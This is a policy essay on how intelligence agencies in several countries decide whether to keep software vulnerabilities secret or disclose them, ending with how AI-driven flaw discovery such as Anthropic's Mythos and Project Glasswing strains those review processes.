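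The agency gives up more when it publishes warnings. In August 2020 the NSA and the FBI described Drovorub, malicious Linux software that they attributed to Russian military intelligence, in enough detail for defenders to detect it. The Russians could then see what the Americans knew and change their methods. Such warnings usually describe other countries' hacking, though, so they are weak evidence of how the NSA weighs flaws that it uses itself.

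The strongest counterargument is that offense improves defense. Dickie George, who once led the defensive side, told CyberScoop that the technical staff on both sides had worked "hand-in-hand" for years, sharing techniques. The review group agreed that people learn both by penetrating systems and by trying to block penetration. DES is an example, because its designers knew a secret attack and so could build a cipher that resisted it.

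The harm from favoring offense depends on whether the two missions are what Biber calls substitutes, where more work on one makes the other harder, or complements, where it makes the other easier. Suppose the specialist with ten units of attention learns how attackers think while spying, so that a fifth of each unit spent on spying also counts as defensive work. With the same bonus for spying, the specialist now puts all ten units into spying and none into defense. Yet the country loses less than 4% compared with the best possible split, down from 11% without this overlap. If the skills do carry over, heavily favoring offense does less damage than it appears to.

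The two missions help each other when staff are learning their trade, but they conflict when the agency decides what to do with a particular flaw. An NSA hacker who moves to the defensive side brings years of experience with how intruders think. But the hacker's knowledge of one Windows flaw helps a hospital only if the agency tells Microsoft, and then the hacker's colleagues on the offensive side lose that way in.

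Research on other agencies is similarly divided. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model of agency design, found that combining competing missions can be better when the underlying tasks need coordination, even though it blurs the agency's priorities. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or organisations.

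The NSA's dealings with Microsoft illustrate the conflict. According to Dukes, his staff worked with the company for almost two years, from 2012 to 2014, to limit an attack called "pass the hash", in which an intruder logs in with a stolen scrambled copy of a password. According to the Post, other NSA staff were using EternalBlue against Windows during the same period. Dukes told FCW (2016) that companies sometimes had trouble separating the agency's two missions, and EternalBlue gave Microsoft good reason to have that trouble.

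### How well does the record fit?

The evidence suggests that the NSA's structure pulls it toward offense, but doesn't support a precise estimate of how far. The review group, which had access to officials and classified material, described the mechanism the theory predicts. The agency merged its defenders into the larger spying side, then gave them their own directorate again within about three years. A deputy director called the government's spending lopsided.

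None of this proves that the agency does less defense than it should. Spying may cost more, or presidents may want more of it for good reasons. In theory, an agency will put too little effort into the goal that is hard to measure, but testing that properly requires knowing how much defense an unbiased agency would do. One could compare the United States with countries that assign the two missions differently, though they also differ in many other ways.

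Another test is a change the NSA made in January 2020, when it began taking public credit for some of the flaws it reports, which gives its defenders something to show Congress. If the theory is right, the agency should have disclosed more flaws after that date, especially in famous products that make headlines, with little change for equally dangerous flaws in obscure products. The flaws it has taken credit for are in well-known products, which fits the theory, but only one annual count is public, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

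## Do other countries' arrangements lead to different choices?

If combining the two missions pushes an agency toward offense, governments that put their defenders outside the spy agency should keep fewer flaws secret. Hardly any government publishes the counts needed to test this, but several have published their rules, British inspectors have sat in on a decision meeting, and researchers have traced what happens to flaws that companies report in China.

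| Country | Main defensive body | Where it sits | Who decides whether to keep a flaw, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Inside GCHQ | A board usually chaired by an NCSC official |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Inside the Australian Signals Directorate | Technical experts, then a board of senior managers |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Inside the Communications Security Establishment | A board with one chair from each mission |
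| France | ANSSI | Under the prime minister | No published procedure |
| Germany | BSI | Under the interior ministry | No published procedure |
| Netherlands | National Cyber Security Centre | Under the justice ministry | The intelligence services themselves; for the police, a judge must approve any delay |
| China | Several state databases | Various ministries, including the Ministry of State Security | No published procedure |

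### Britain puts a defender in the chair

GCHQ published its Equities Process in November 2018, a year after the White House released the American charter. Under its rules, officials presume that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and they keep one secret only for what IPCO, the surveillance watchdog, calls a "clear and overriding national security benefit".

According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, a technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies looks at each flaw first. An Equity Board then considers it, with members from other departments "as required". The chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also runs an oversight committee, which can take cases the board refers to it.

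If GCHQ had found the imagined flaw in the file-sharing server, a defender would therefore have run both the board meeting and any further discussion. A White House official chairs the American board, and the defenders from Homeland Security have only one of its ten seats. But the British chief executive works for the director of GCHQ, who is also responsible for spying. The health department would attend only if someone thought to invite it, much as in Washington.

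The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but complained that almost all the people deciding seemed to come from the intelligence community. It wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations. Ian Levy of the NCSC defended keeping the defenders inside. In remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine, he argued that if the NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or have a say. Levy had an obvious interest in this arrangement, but his argument is serious, because moving the defenders out would not by itself change the work of the people who find flaws for spying.

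Britain also has the best outside evidence on how such decisions are made. IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 to examine the process and observed one board meeting. They reported evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time". The public American charter doesn't address that aggregate risk either. The inspectors also wanted the Foreign Secretary, the minister responsible for GCHQ, to see more of the decisions.

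By January 2022 IPCO judged that the process was working effectively and that officials recorded their reasons in enough detail, according to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*. But IPCO had a new question about how flaws that other British public bodies found or bought would reach the process, which GCHQ runs for the whole government. In December 2022 the government put IPCO's oversight into law.

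Such inspections can show that officials gave reasons, but not whether they gave a hospital's safety the right weight. IPCO's published findings on the process do not include the number of flaws kept or disclosed. The only British figure comes from Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, who told The Cipher Brief that the default in both Britain and the United States meant "releasing over 90 percent of the vulnerabilities we find". He gave no breakdown, so his figure has the same weaknesses as the NSA's 91%.

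The watchdog is also short of money. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra funding, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. According to the same report, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ in 2023 to check their removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops, and neither could locate a considerable number of devices that might have held material classified up to top secret. Most were encrypted or needed a PIN. The check concerned intercepted data, not exploits, but it is relevant to exploit theft because Peter Williams used a portable drive to take the code from Trenchant.

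### Australia and Canada

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published its principles for disclosing vulnerabilities in March 2019. Its stated default is "when we find a weakness, we disclose it." According to ASD's *Responsible release principles for cyber security vulnerabilities*, a group of technical experts considers each flaw, and if they agree to release it, the agency does so. If they want to keep it, they must also consider how to reduce the risk, and the case needs at least one more review, by a board of senior managers who can still decide to release it.

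Unlike the American charter, the principles also include a condition that is enough by itself to require disclosure. ASD will disclose a flaw if it thinks a malicious actor is *likely* to discover and exploit it. How much this constrains the agency depends on what "likely" means. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw would have an even chance of rediscovery only after about 12 years, so an official who read "likely" as "more likely than not" would rarely have to disclose anything on this ground. An official who thought 10% a year was likely enough would disclose a great deal.

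ASD sends an annual report on all its decisions to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, with a copy to the defense minister. The public gets neither the report nor a total.

In Canada the two missions share control. According to the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), its Equities Review Board has one chair from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and one from signals intelligence, and it decides by consensus. The other members come from CSE's research branch, the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, so nobody on the board represents hospitals, commerce or diplomacy. If the board can't agree on a flaw, the decision goes to the heads of the two sides and then, if they can't agree, to the chief of CSE, who runs both missions. In the United States a dispute leaves the NSA and goes to the National Security Council.

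On paper, Canada's rules are broader than the American ones in one respect. They apply to flaws CSE discovered "or otherwise obtained", and they mention no exception for flaws bought under a secrecy agreement. But officials also consider whether an ally supplied the flaw and has already assessed it under a similar process. If the NSA passed on the server flaw after an American decision to keep it, CSE might give that decision some weight, even though it was made with American hospitals in mind.

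Canada's presumption in favor of disclosure is also softer than Australia's. CSE's *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet* says the agency's "default position" is to take the time to assess each flaw carefully, which in most cases means disclosing it, and that the process favors disclosure unless there is a very good reason not to. McAfee credited CSE with a report in May 2018, and Microsoft did so that November, more than a year before the NSA first let Microsoft credit it by name.

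Canada's intelligence watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), began a review of the framework in September 2023. NSIRA has access to all of CSE's information except cabinet confidences, so it could find out what share of flaws CSE keeps and why. NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment's Equities Management Framework* (2025) lists the review as "Submitted", but as of June 2026 NSIRA had posted only the letters announcing it.

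Another drawback of housing defenders with spies is that some outside researchers may hesitate to report flaws they discover to a spy agency. The NCSC has tried to reassure them by promising that flaws they report will stay out of the Equities Process, according to SecurityWeek. The Dais, a Canadian think tank, argues that the practices of the Canadian centre and its parent agency, CSE, are opaque and may discourage people from reporting. It also notes that researchers in Canada risk criminal liability for finding flaws at all, so it is hard to know how much of any reluctance is due to CSE.

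### Defenders outside the spy agency

France created its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009 and placed it under the prime minister's office. ANSSI protects government systems and important companies, and has no spying mission. A separate service, the DGSE, handles foreign intelligence, and the armed forces handle military hacking. French officials presented this separation as a strength in a 2018 strategic review, partly because companies are more willing to let a purely defensive agency into their networks.

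But France has published no equivalent of the British or American procedures for handling flaws its spies find. If the DGSE found the server flaw, outsiders don't know whether it would tell ANSSI. France could have an excellent classified process or none, so outsiders can't tell how separating the two agencies affects what happens to secret flaws.

The effect of separation is easier to see for flaws that companies report. A French law of August 2023 requires software makers to tell ANSSI about significant flaws in their products. ANSSI can order a maker to warn its users, and can warn them itself if the maker refuses. ANSSI has no use for a reported flaw except getting it fixed. Nothing public rules out ANSSI quietly passing a report to the DGSE, but it would gain little and would risk the trust its work depends on.

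Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grew out of a cipher office in the foreign intelligence service and became a separate agency in 1991, but it still answers to a minister who wants the police to be able to get into phones. The interior ministry oversees the BSI, the federal criminal police, and ZITiS, an office set up in 2017 to develop surveillance tools for the police and domestic intelligence. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org, citing internal documents, reported that the BSI had helped the criminal police develop software for monitoring suspects' computers.

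German officials, researchers and politicians have argued for years about a rule for handling flaws. In June 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to one state's police surveillance law as inadmissible, but said the state's duty to protect people required rules on how the authorities decide whether to close an unknown flaw or use it. That December a new coalition government took office with an agreement that went further than any of the English-speaking allies had. It promised that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open, and that a more independent BSI would lead efforts to close them. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing such a law.

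The Dutch have a stricter rule for the police than for spies. Police who use an unknown flaw to enter a suspect's device must report it to the maker, and a prosecutor who wants to delay the report needs an investigating judge's approval, so the people who want to use the flaw don't make the decision. Bought tools weaken the rule, as they do in the United States. The police can't report a flaw they don't know about, and the Dutch justice inspectorate found that they mostly relied on commercial software whose seller did not reveal which flaws it used.

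The Dutch intelligence services follow their own policy. In 2019 Kees Verhoeven, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would have sent unknown flaws found by the intelligence services, the military and the police to one assessment body. It had not become law when he left parliament in 2021. Supporters wanted the same standards for every agency. The objections, like those in Washington, are that more officials would know each secret and that allies might stop sharing flaws they wanted kept secret.

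### China's 48-hour rule

China, by contrast, requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued rules on flaws in network products, which took effect that September. Makers must report flaws to MIIT within 48 hours, according to a summary on the Atlantic Council's *Dakota Cary* page. The rules also restrict what researchers can publish before a patch exists, and bar them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker.

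Some of the Chinese rules are ordinary protective regulation, since they make companies fix flaws promptly and deny attackers a head start by limiting early publication. From September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to report flaws to public authorities within 24 hours. But it covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, while China's rules also cover flaws that nobody else has found. A report to MIIT can therefore give the Chinese government a working zero-day while the maker is still writing the patch.

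An early case showed that the ministry would enforce prompt reporting to itself. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used on a vast number of servers, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the program. MIIT suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

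*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced which bodies could see a report after it reached MIIT. It drew on Chinese regulations, official websites and the documentation of the government's flaw databases. It found that MIIT shares reports with the national computer emergency response center, which shares them with partners that include a Beijing arm of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency.

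This establishes a route, but the study could not trace any particular flaw along it to an attack. Others have been more definite. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, the study "makes clear" that the government passes the information to state-sponsored hackers. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, had already asserted that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. The claim is plausible, since a spy agency that receives unpatched flaws in foreign software would have to decide against using them, and the published rules do not require that.

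### Do Chinese spies use what they are told?

The earliest evidence predates the rule. The MSS runs the CNNVD, one of China's databases of software flaws, which is supposed to warn Chinese organisations about them. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company that the CIA's venture fund once backed, compared when the CNNVD and its American counterpart had listed the same flaws over two years. The CNNVD was usually faster, with an average delay of 13 days against 33. But it was slow to list some of the most dangerous flaws, including one in Microsoft Office that a Chinese hacking group was using at the time.

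Recorded Future concluded that the MSS was holding back entries while it assessed whether its hackers could use the flaws. The delays could have more innocent explanations, since a dangerous flaw may need more checking and any large set of dates will contain outliers. The CNNVD's later changes to the dates are harder to explain innocently. In March 2018 Recorded Future reported that the CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 entries the company had singled out as suspicious, which removed the delays from the record.

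These flaws were already public in the United States, so the delays did little harm to American hospitals. Chinese organisations that relied on their own government's database were the most exposed. If Recorded Future is right, a spy agency that controlled its country's warning system was willing to leave organisations in its own country uninformed. That would be more direct evidence of the danger of combining the two missions than anything public about the NSA.

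In its annual security report for 2022, Microsoft listed several zero-days that China-based groups had used and judged that the increase in zero-day use "likely" reflected the first full year of the 2021 reporting rule. The company sees attacks on a very large number of machines, but its argument rested mainly on timing, which doesn't fit every flaw on the list. Chinese hackers used one of them, in SolarWinds file-transfer software, in July 2021, before the rule took effect.

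If the rule had caused a rise, the rise should also have lasted. In its yearly counts, Google attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and they include only attacks that someone detected and traced to China, so they neither confirm nor refute Microsoft's reading. They do show that the rule has not produced a very large increase that outsiders can see.

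Hacking contests provide a more specific link. Since 2018, Chinese researchers have mostly stayed away from foreign contests because of government pressure, and have shown their discoveries at events such as the Tianfu Cup in Chengdu. One item on Microsoft's list was a flaw in its Exchange email software that a contestant demonstrated there in October 2021 and that attackers were using within days. Files later leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, included a chat in which employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

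The i-Soon chat is the best public evidence that flaws move from Chinese researchers through a ministry toward hackers, because the employees were not writing for outsiders. But the chat is about flaws from a contest that went through the police ministry. No public document yet shows an MSS operation using a flaw from a company's 48-hour report.

### Does separation change the decision?

These countries give supporters of separation a reasonable case. The clearest sign of a government sacrificing its own defenders comes from China, where a spy ministry runs a warning database. In France, companies send their reports to an agency that has no use for an unpatched flaw. Germany's government was the only one that promised to stop keeping flaws altogether, and it planned to put a separate defensive agency in charge.

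The same countries also give reasons to doubt that different arrangements lead to different choices. Germany's promise never became law. France, Germany and the Netherlands have published less about how their spies handle software flaws than Britain, Australia and Canada, which keep their defenders inside their signals intelligence agencies. In Britain, defenders chair the board. China differs from France in its courts, press and politics as well as in how it organises its agencies. Even if the MSS had no database of its own, it could still demand whatever MIIT received.

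A hypothetical example illustrates Levy's argument. Suppose a country's spies find 100 flaws a year, and outside researchers report another 20 to its defenders, who always pass them to the makers. If the defenders work inside the spy agency and argue at every meeting, the agency discloses 90 of the 100, and the makers learn of 110 in total. If the defenders leave and the spies decide alone, the agency might disclose only 80, and the total falls to 100. Separation then increases the total only if researchers report more than ten additional flaws because the defenders are independent.

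These figures are invented, and a government can avoid the loss by giving a separate defensive agency a seat at the meeting, as the United States does with Homeland Security. The example still shows two different effects. Moving the defenders out probably matters more for flaws that outsiders report to the government than for flaws that spies find. For the second kind, it matters more who attends the meeting and who settles a tie.

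Even complete counts would be hard to compare. A strong agency might find 100 flaws and keep ten, while a weak one finds five, can't turn any into a reliable exploit, and discloses them all. The weak agency's disclosure rate would be 100% against the strong one's 90%, but only because it lacked the skill to use what it found. Offensive capacity does vary widely. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council study, based on interviews with researchers and officials, which suggested that even the United States must strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive with China.

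The English-speaking countries also aren't independent tests of one design, because their agencies share intelligence and security flaws, and their rules are similar. A smaller ally can disclose more flaws without losing as much intelligence if a larger one keeps flaws secret and shares what it collects with them. If Canada reported every flaw it found, its record would look admirable, but it would depend partly on the NSA's secrecy.

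## What changes when AI finds flaws by the thousand?

Officials in Washington, London and Canberra discuss software flaws one at a time, which worked when specialists found perhaps a hundred a year. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands in a few weeks.

### Thousands found, hundreds repaired

According to Anthropic, the model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human help. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and an attacker could use it to crash firewalls and servers. Niels Provos, who made the mistake as a doctoral student, said most hackers would have skipped his code because they assumed others had already searched it. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon* reports that the search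 took two days, also turned up several dozen other issues and, by Anthropic's figure, cost about $20,000 in computing.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

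Most of the flaws Anthropic counts as found still need to be checked, reported or fixed. Its update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75.

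Anthropic also runs a dashboard covering flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's May figures, and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones. The November total of flagged flaws comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck.

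| Anthropic's scans of open-source software | 22 May 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Glasswing's partners, who mostly scan their own code, found far more. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own finds bring the total to about 135,000, of which more than 33,000 are of high or critical severity. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), the partners' data came from 33 organisations, and developers had released just over 9,300 patches, or 7% of the total. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times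 higher, but that is a guess from a small survey, and the organisations that found the most flaws may have been the most likely to answer.

Outsiders have other doubts about these figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, against 51.3% for the maintainers. In November, Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard showed 629. The company waits before publishing details of a patched flaw, which may explain part of the gap. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to the company's refusal to release details.

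Even the lowest of these counts, 217 repairs in seven months, is more than five times the 39 flaws that the US government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. Other companies now have similar models. Researchers used an OpenAI model to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and companies and government agencies rushed to patch them in October 2026. That month Anthropic also offered a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to more security teams after vetting them.

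### A monthly meeting and 5,000 flaws

The White House reviewed about 100 flaws in one year around 2015, or roughly eight for each monthly meeting of the review board. If the NSA used a model like Mythos and found 5,000 flaws in a year, about as many as Anthropic reported to maintainers in seven months, the board would have about 417 to consider at each meeting. At ten minutes per flaw, each meeting would last almost 70 hours.

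The board could approve most cases without discussion if the specialists had already agreed on them. But the specialists have only seven business days to settle objections, and each department has to judge how much it depends on hundreds of unfamiliar programs. An overworked official at Homeland Security would probably accept the NSA's recommendation in most cases, which the review exists to prevent.

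Retained flaws would also accumulate. If the government kept 9% of the 5,000, it would add 450 a year, and the charter requires the board to review each of them annually. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7%, outsiders would find about 26 of those 450 in the first year, compared with about three from a stock of 50.

An agency could also avoid keeping a stock of flaws. If a model can find a flaw and write an exploit in a day or two, operators can wait until they have a target, use what the model finds, and submit the flaw to the board afterwards. The charter sets no deadline for submission and covers only flaws the government knows about, so a flaw nobody has looked for yet doesn't need a review. The board's annual figures might then look excellent even though the agency was breaking into as many networks as before.

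### Secrets that don't keep

AI changes the value of a flaw, the chance that an adversary gets it, and the harm that would follow, which together determine whether keeping it secret is worth the risk.

Rediscovery should become more likely because each searcher now finds a larger share of the flaws. If a program has 100 equally hidden flaws and two teams each find five, each flaw one team finds has a 5% chance of also being found by the other. If each team uses a model that finds 60, the chance is 60%. Two teams using similar models would probably overlap even more, since the models are likely to find the same mistakes.

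Some of the old clues about which flaws would stay secret may no longer work. A former manager of exploit developers told RAND that the best sign was finding a flaw in code others had already searched thoroughly. The OpenBSD flaw was in such code, and Mythos found it in a two-day search.

Measurements of rediscovery by AI are still poor. In September, Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the 2,736 flaws in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them, which is under 1% in five months. By November the company had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. If these are all among the 7,349 findings it had made public by then, as the September duplicates were, duplicates make up 23% of them. But Claude may have found some of these flaws twice, so the share that other people found could be much lower.

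Suppose AI raises the chance that criminals find the imagined file-server flaw from 5.7% a year to 40%. If they would do $200 million of damage to hospitals, keeping the flaw secret for a year has an expected harm of $80 million, four times the $20 million the ministry's correspondence is worth. Using the flaw briefly could still be worthwhile. The chance that criminals find it in the first month is about 4%, for an expected harm of $8 million. If operators can copy the ministry's archive in that month and get half the year's value, they gain $10 million. Over the other 11 months, they would gain another $10 million at an expected harm of about $72 million, so the government should report the flaw after the first month.

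This calculation treats every rediscovery as a disaster, but defenders may find the flaw first. If a Glasswing partner finds the server flaw and the company patches it, hospitals are safer and the NSA only loses its way in. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article, predicted that companies would patch flaws that spy agencies everywhere had held for years, and that the agencies would scramble to find new ones. The article also claims, without giving evidence, that some of the flaws Mythos found were existing government exploits.

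Defenders can break an agency's exploit without knowing about the flaw it uses. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that in October, Anthropic used Claude to look for code that programs needlessly expose to strangers. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, let users who hadn't logged in reach 4,500 lines of experimental code. Its maintainers blocked these users from reaching about 20% of its code. Any secret exploit that relied on that access stopped working.

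### Cheap replacements

The most a retained flaw can be worth falls as other ways in get cheaper. Suppose the NSA could find another way into the ministry for $1 million, including the work of making the exploit reliable. Keeping the server flaw secret would be worth at most $1 million a year. With $200 million of possible damage, the government should disclose the flaw if the yearly chance of losing the secret is above 0.5%. All published estimates of the rediscovery rate are higher than that.

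Flaws are getting cheaper. According to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, an AI tool Microsoft tested on the core of Linux took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. The NSA reportedly paid far more for usable flaws a decade ago, but the prices aren't directly comparable, because a crash like the one in OpenBSD doesn't let a spy read anyone's messages.

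The supply of flaws may also shrink. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who published the charter, has compared AI's effect on old software to a "great cleansing forest fire". An agency that expects flaws to become scarce has a reason to hoard the ones that survive. A flaw that the best available model misses after a long search would be harder to replace and less likely to be found by someone else.

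That suggests a new test for the board. Before deciding to keep a flaw, officials could have staff run the strongest public models on the program, without hints, to see whether they find it. If several runs succeed, the claim that "nobody but us" will find the flaw is wrong. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence, since a rival may have a better model and next year's models will be better, but the board could repeat the test every few months.

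AI also changes the argument that one repair makes little difference when a program has many flaws. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 39% chance each year of finding at least one of a program's 100 flaws. If a model finds 95 of them and the maker fixes those, the chance falls to 2.5%. If the attacker then gets a model that makes them 20 times as likely to find each flaw, the chance rises to 41%. Without the 95 repairs, it would be almost 100%.

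### The queue for repairs

The benefits of disclosure depend on someone writing the patch, and maintainers are already overloaded. Several asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. OpenSSL's maintainers received about nine reports a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by October 2026, according to the project's article in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one in ten deserved a published warning. If each report takes an expert one working day, handling 70 a month requires more than three full-time people, up from less than half of one person's time.

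The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service did not describe security flaws. Organisations that pay staff to fix their own code cope better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

When the NSA reports a flaw in volunteer-run software without a patch, the report may protect hospitals less than it used to. The report waits in a queue, and meanwhile a few more people know about the flaw. The agency could help by including a tested patch or by reporting the worst flaws first. The review process can produce a high disclosure rate even if the agency does neither, and nobody outside the government could tell the difference. An agency that wanted to look open could flood maintainers with minor flaws while keeping secret the few it cared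 about.

### Are attackers using the flaws AI finds?

So far, attackers do not seem to be exploiting flaws found with AI's help more often than other flaws. In Garrity's count for the first half of 2026, reported in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), they exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws disclosed in that period. A higher rate would make repairing these flaws more urgent.

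With only fourteen cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. None of the big AI scanning programs ran for the full six months, and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Other counts differ widely. Michael Daniel said in AFP's *Tech debt coming due* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of flaws, while Bloomberg Opinion reported that Google's figure for 2026 was about 0.2%. These figures probably cover different periods and use different definitions.

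None of them measures the chance that an adversary has found a flaw that is still secret, which is the risk that matters most for retention. All 1,061 flaws were public, and most had defenders working on them.

Attackers have become faster, though. The average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count. Daniel said that working demonstrations used to take a month or two to appear and now take hours or days. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, is less worried, arguing in The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* that AI tends to find exotic flaws that are difficult to exploit. Stenberg and Daniel could both be right, since attackers could be exploiting the same small share of flaws much sooner. A hospital that takes months to install patches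 would be in more danger either way.

### Who in the government had Mythos?

The NSA seems to have had Anthropic's Mythos Preview before CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect hospitals. According to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, Axios reported in April 2026, citing two sources, that the NSA was using the model. This was awkward for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

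In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency. It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises the report.

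CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, more than a month after the first reports about the NSA, and still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). By July it was reportedly using the model to check government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). CISA may have had limited use of the model earlier, and its staff shortage may have contributed to the delay.

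The NSA's advantage wasn't permanent. Later in June, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA may also have used AI for defense. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests with Mythos had found flaws in secret government systems, which the NSA's defenders have a duty to protect.

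Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, thought a state with such a model would probably use it to gather intelligence or to prepare access to networks for later. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he said the model would "almost by definition" find flaws that no one else knew of. That would be a new version of NOBUS, in which the flaws stay secret because nobody else has the model. But the NSA never had Mythos to itself. About 50 Glasswing partners were using it at the same time to search the world's most important software, and they had strong reasons to fix the flaws they found.

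### The order that created Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He directed the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check reported flaws and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary.

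The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. An official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that engineers from industry and government would work together to check, rank and fix flaws. A federally funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs the system that receives reports, and the institute's coordination center has handled disclosures for decades.

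Critics in an August Cybersecurity Dive article mostly doubted that Gold Eagle could do much. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well and that Congress had given the government's part of it to CISA. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had questioned the review board's yearly decisions, noted that Treasury lacks both experience with this work and researchers' trust. But she thought a clearinghouse that removed duplicate and false reports could be valuable. She also warned in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a store of unfixed flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers.

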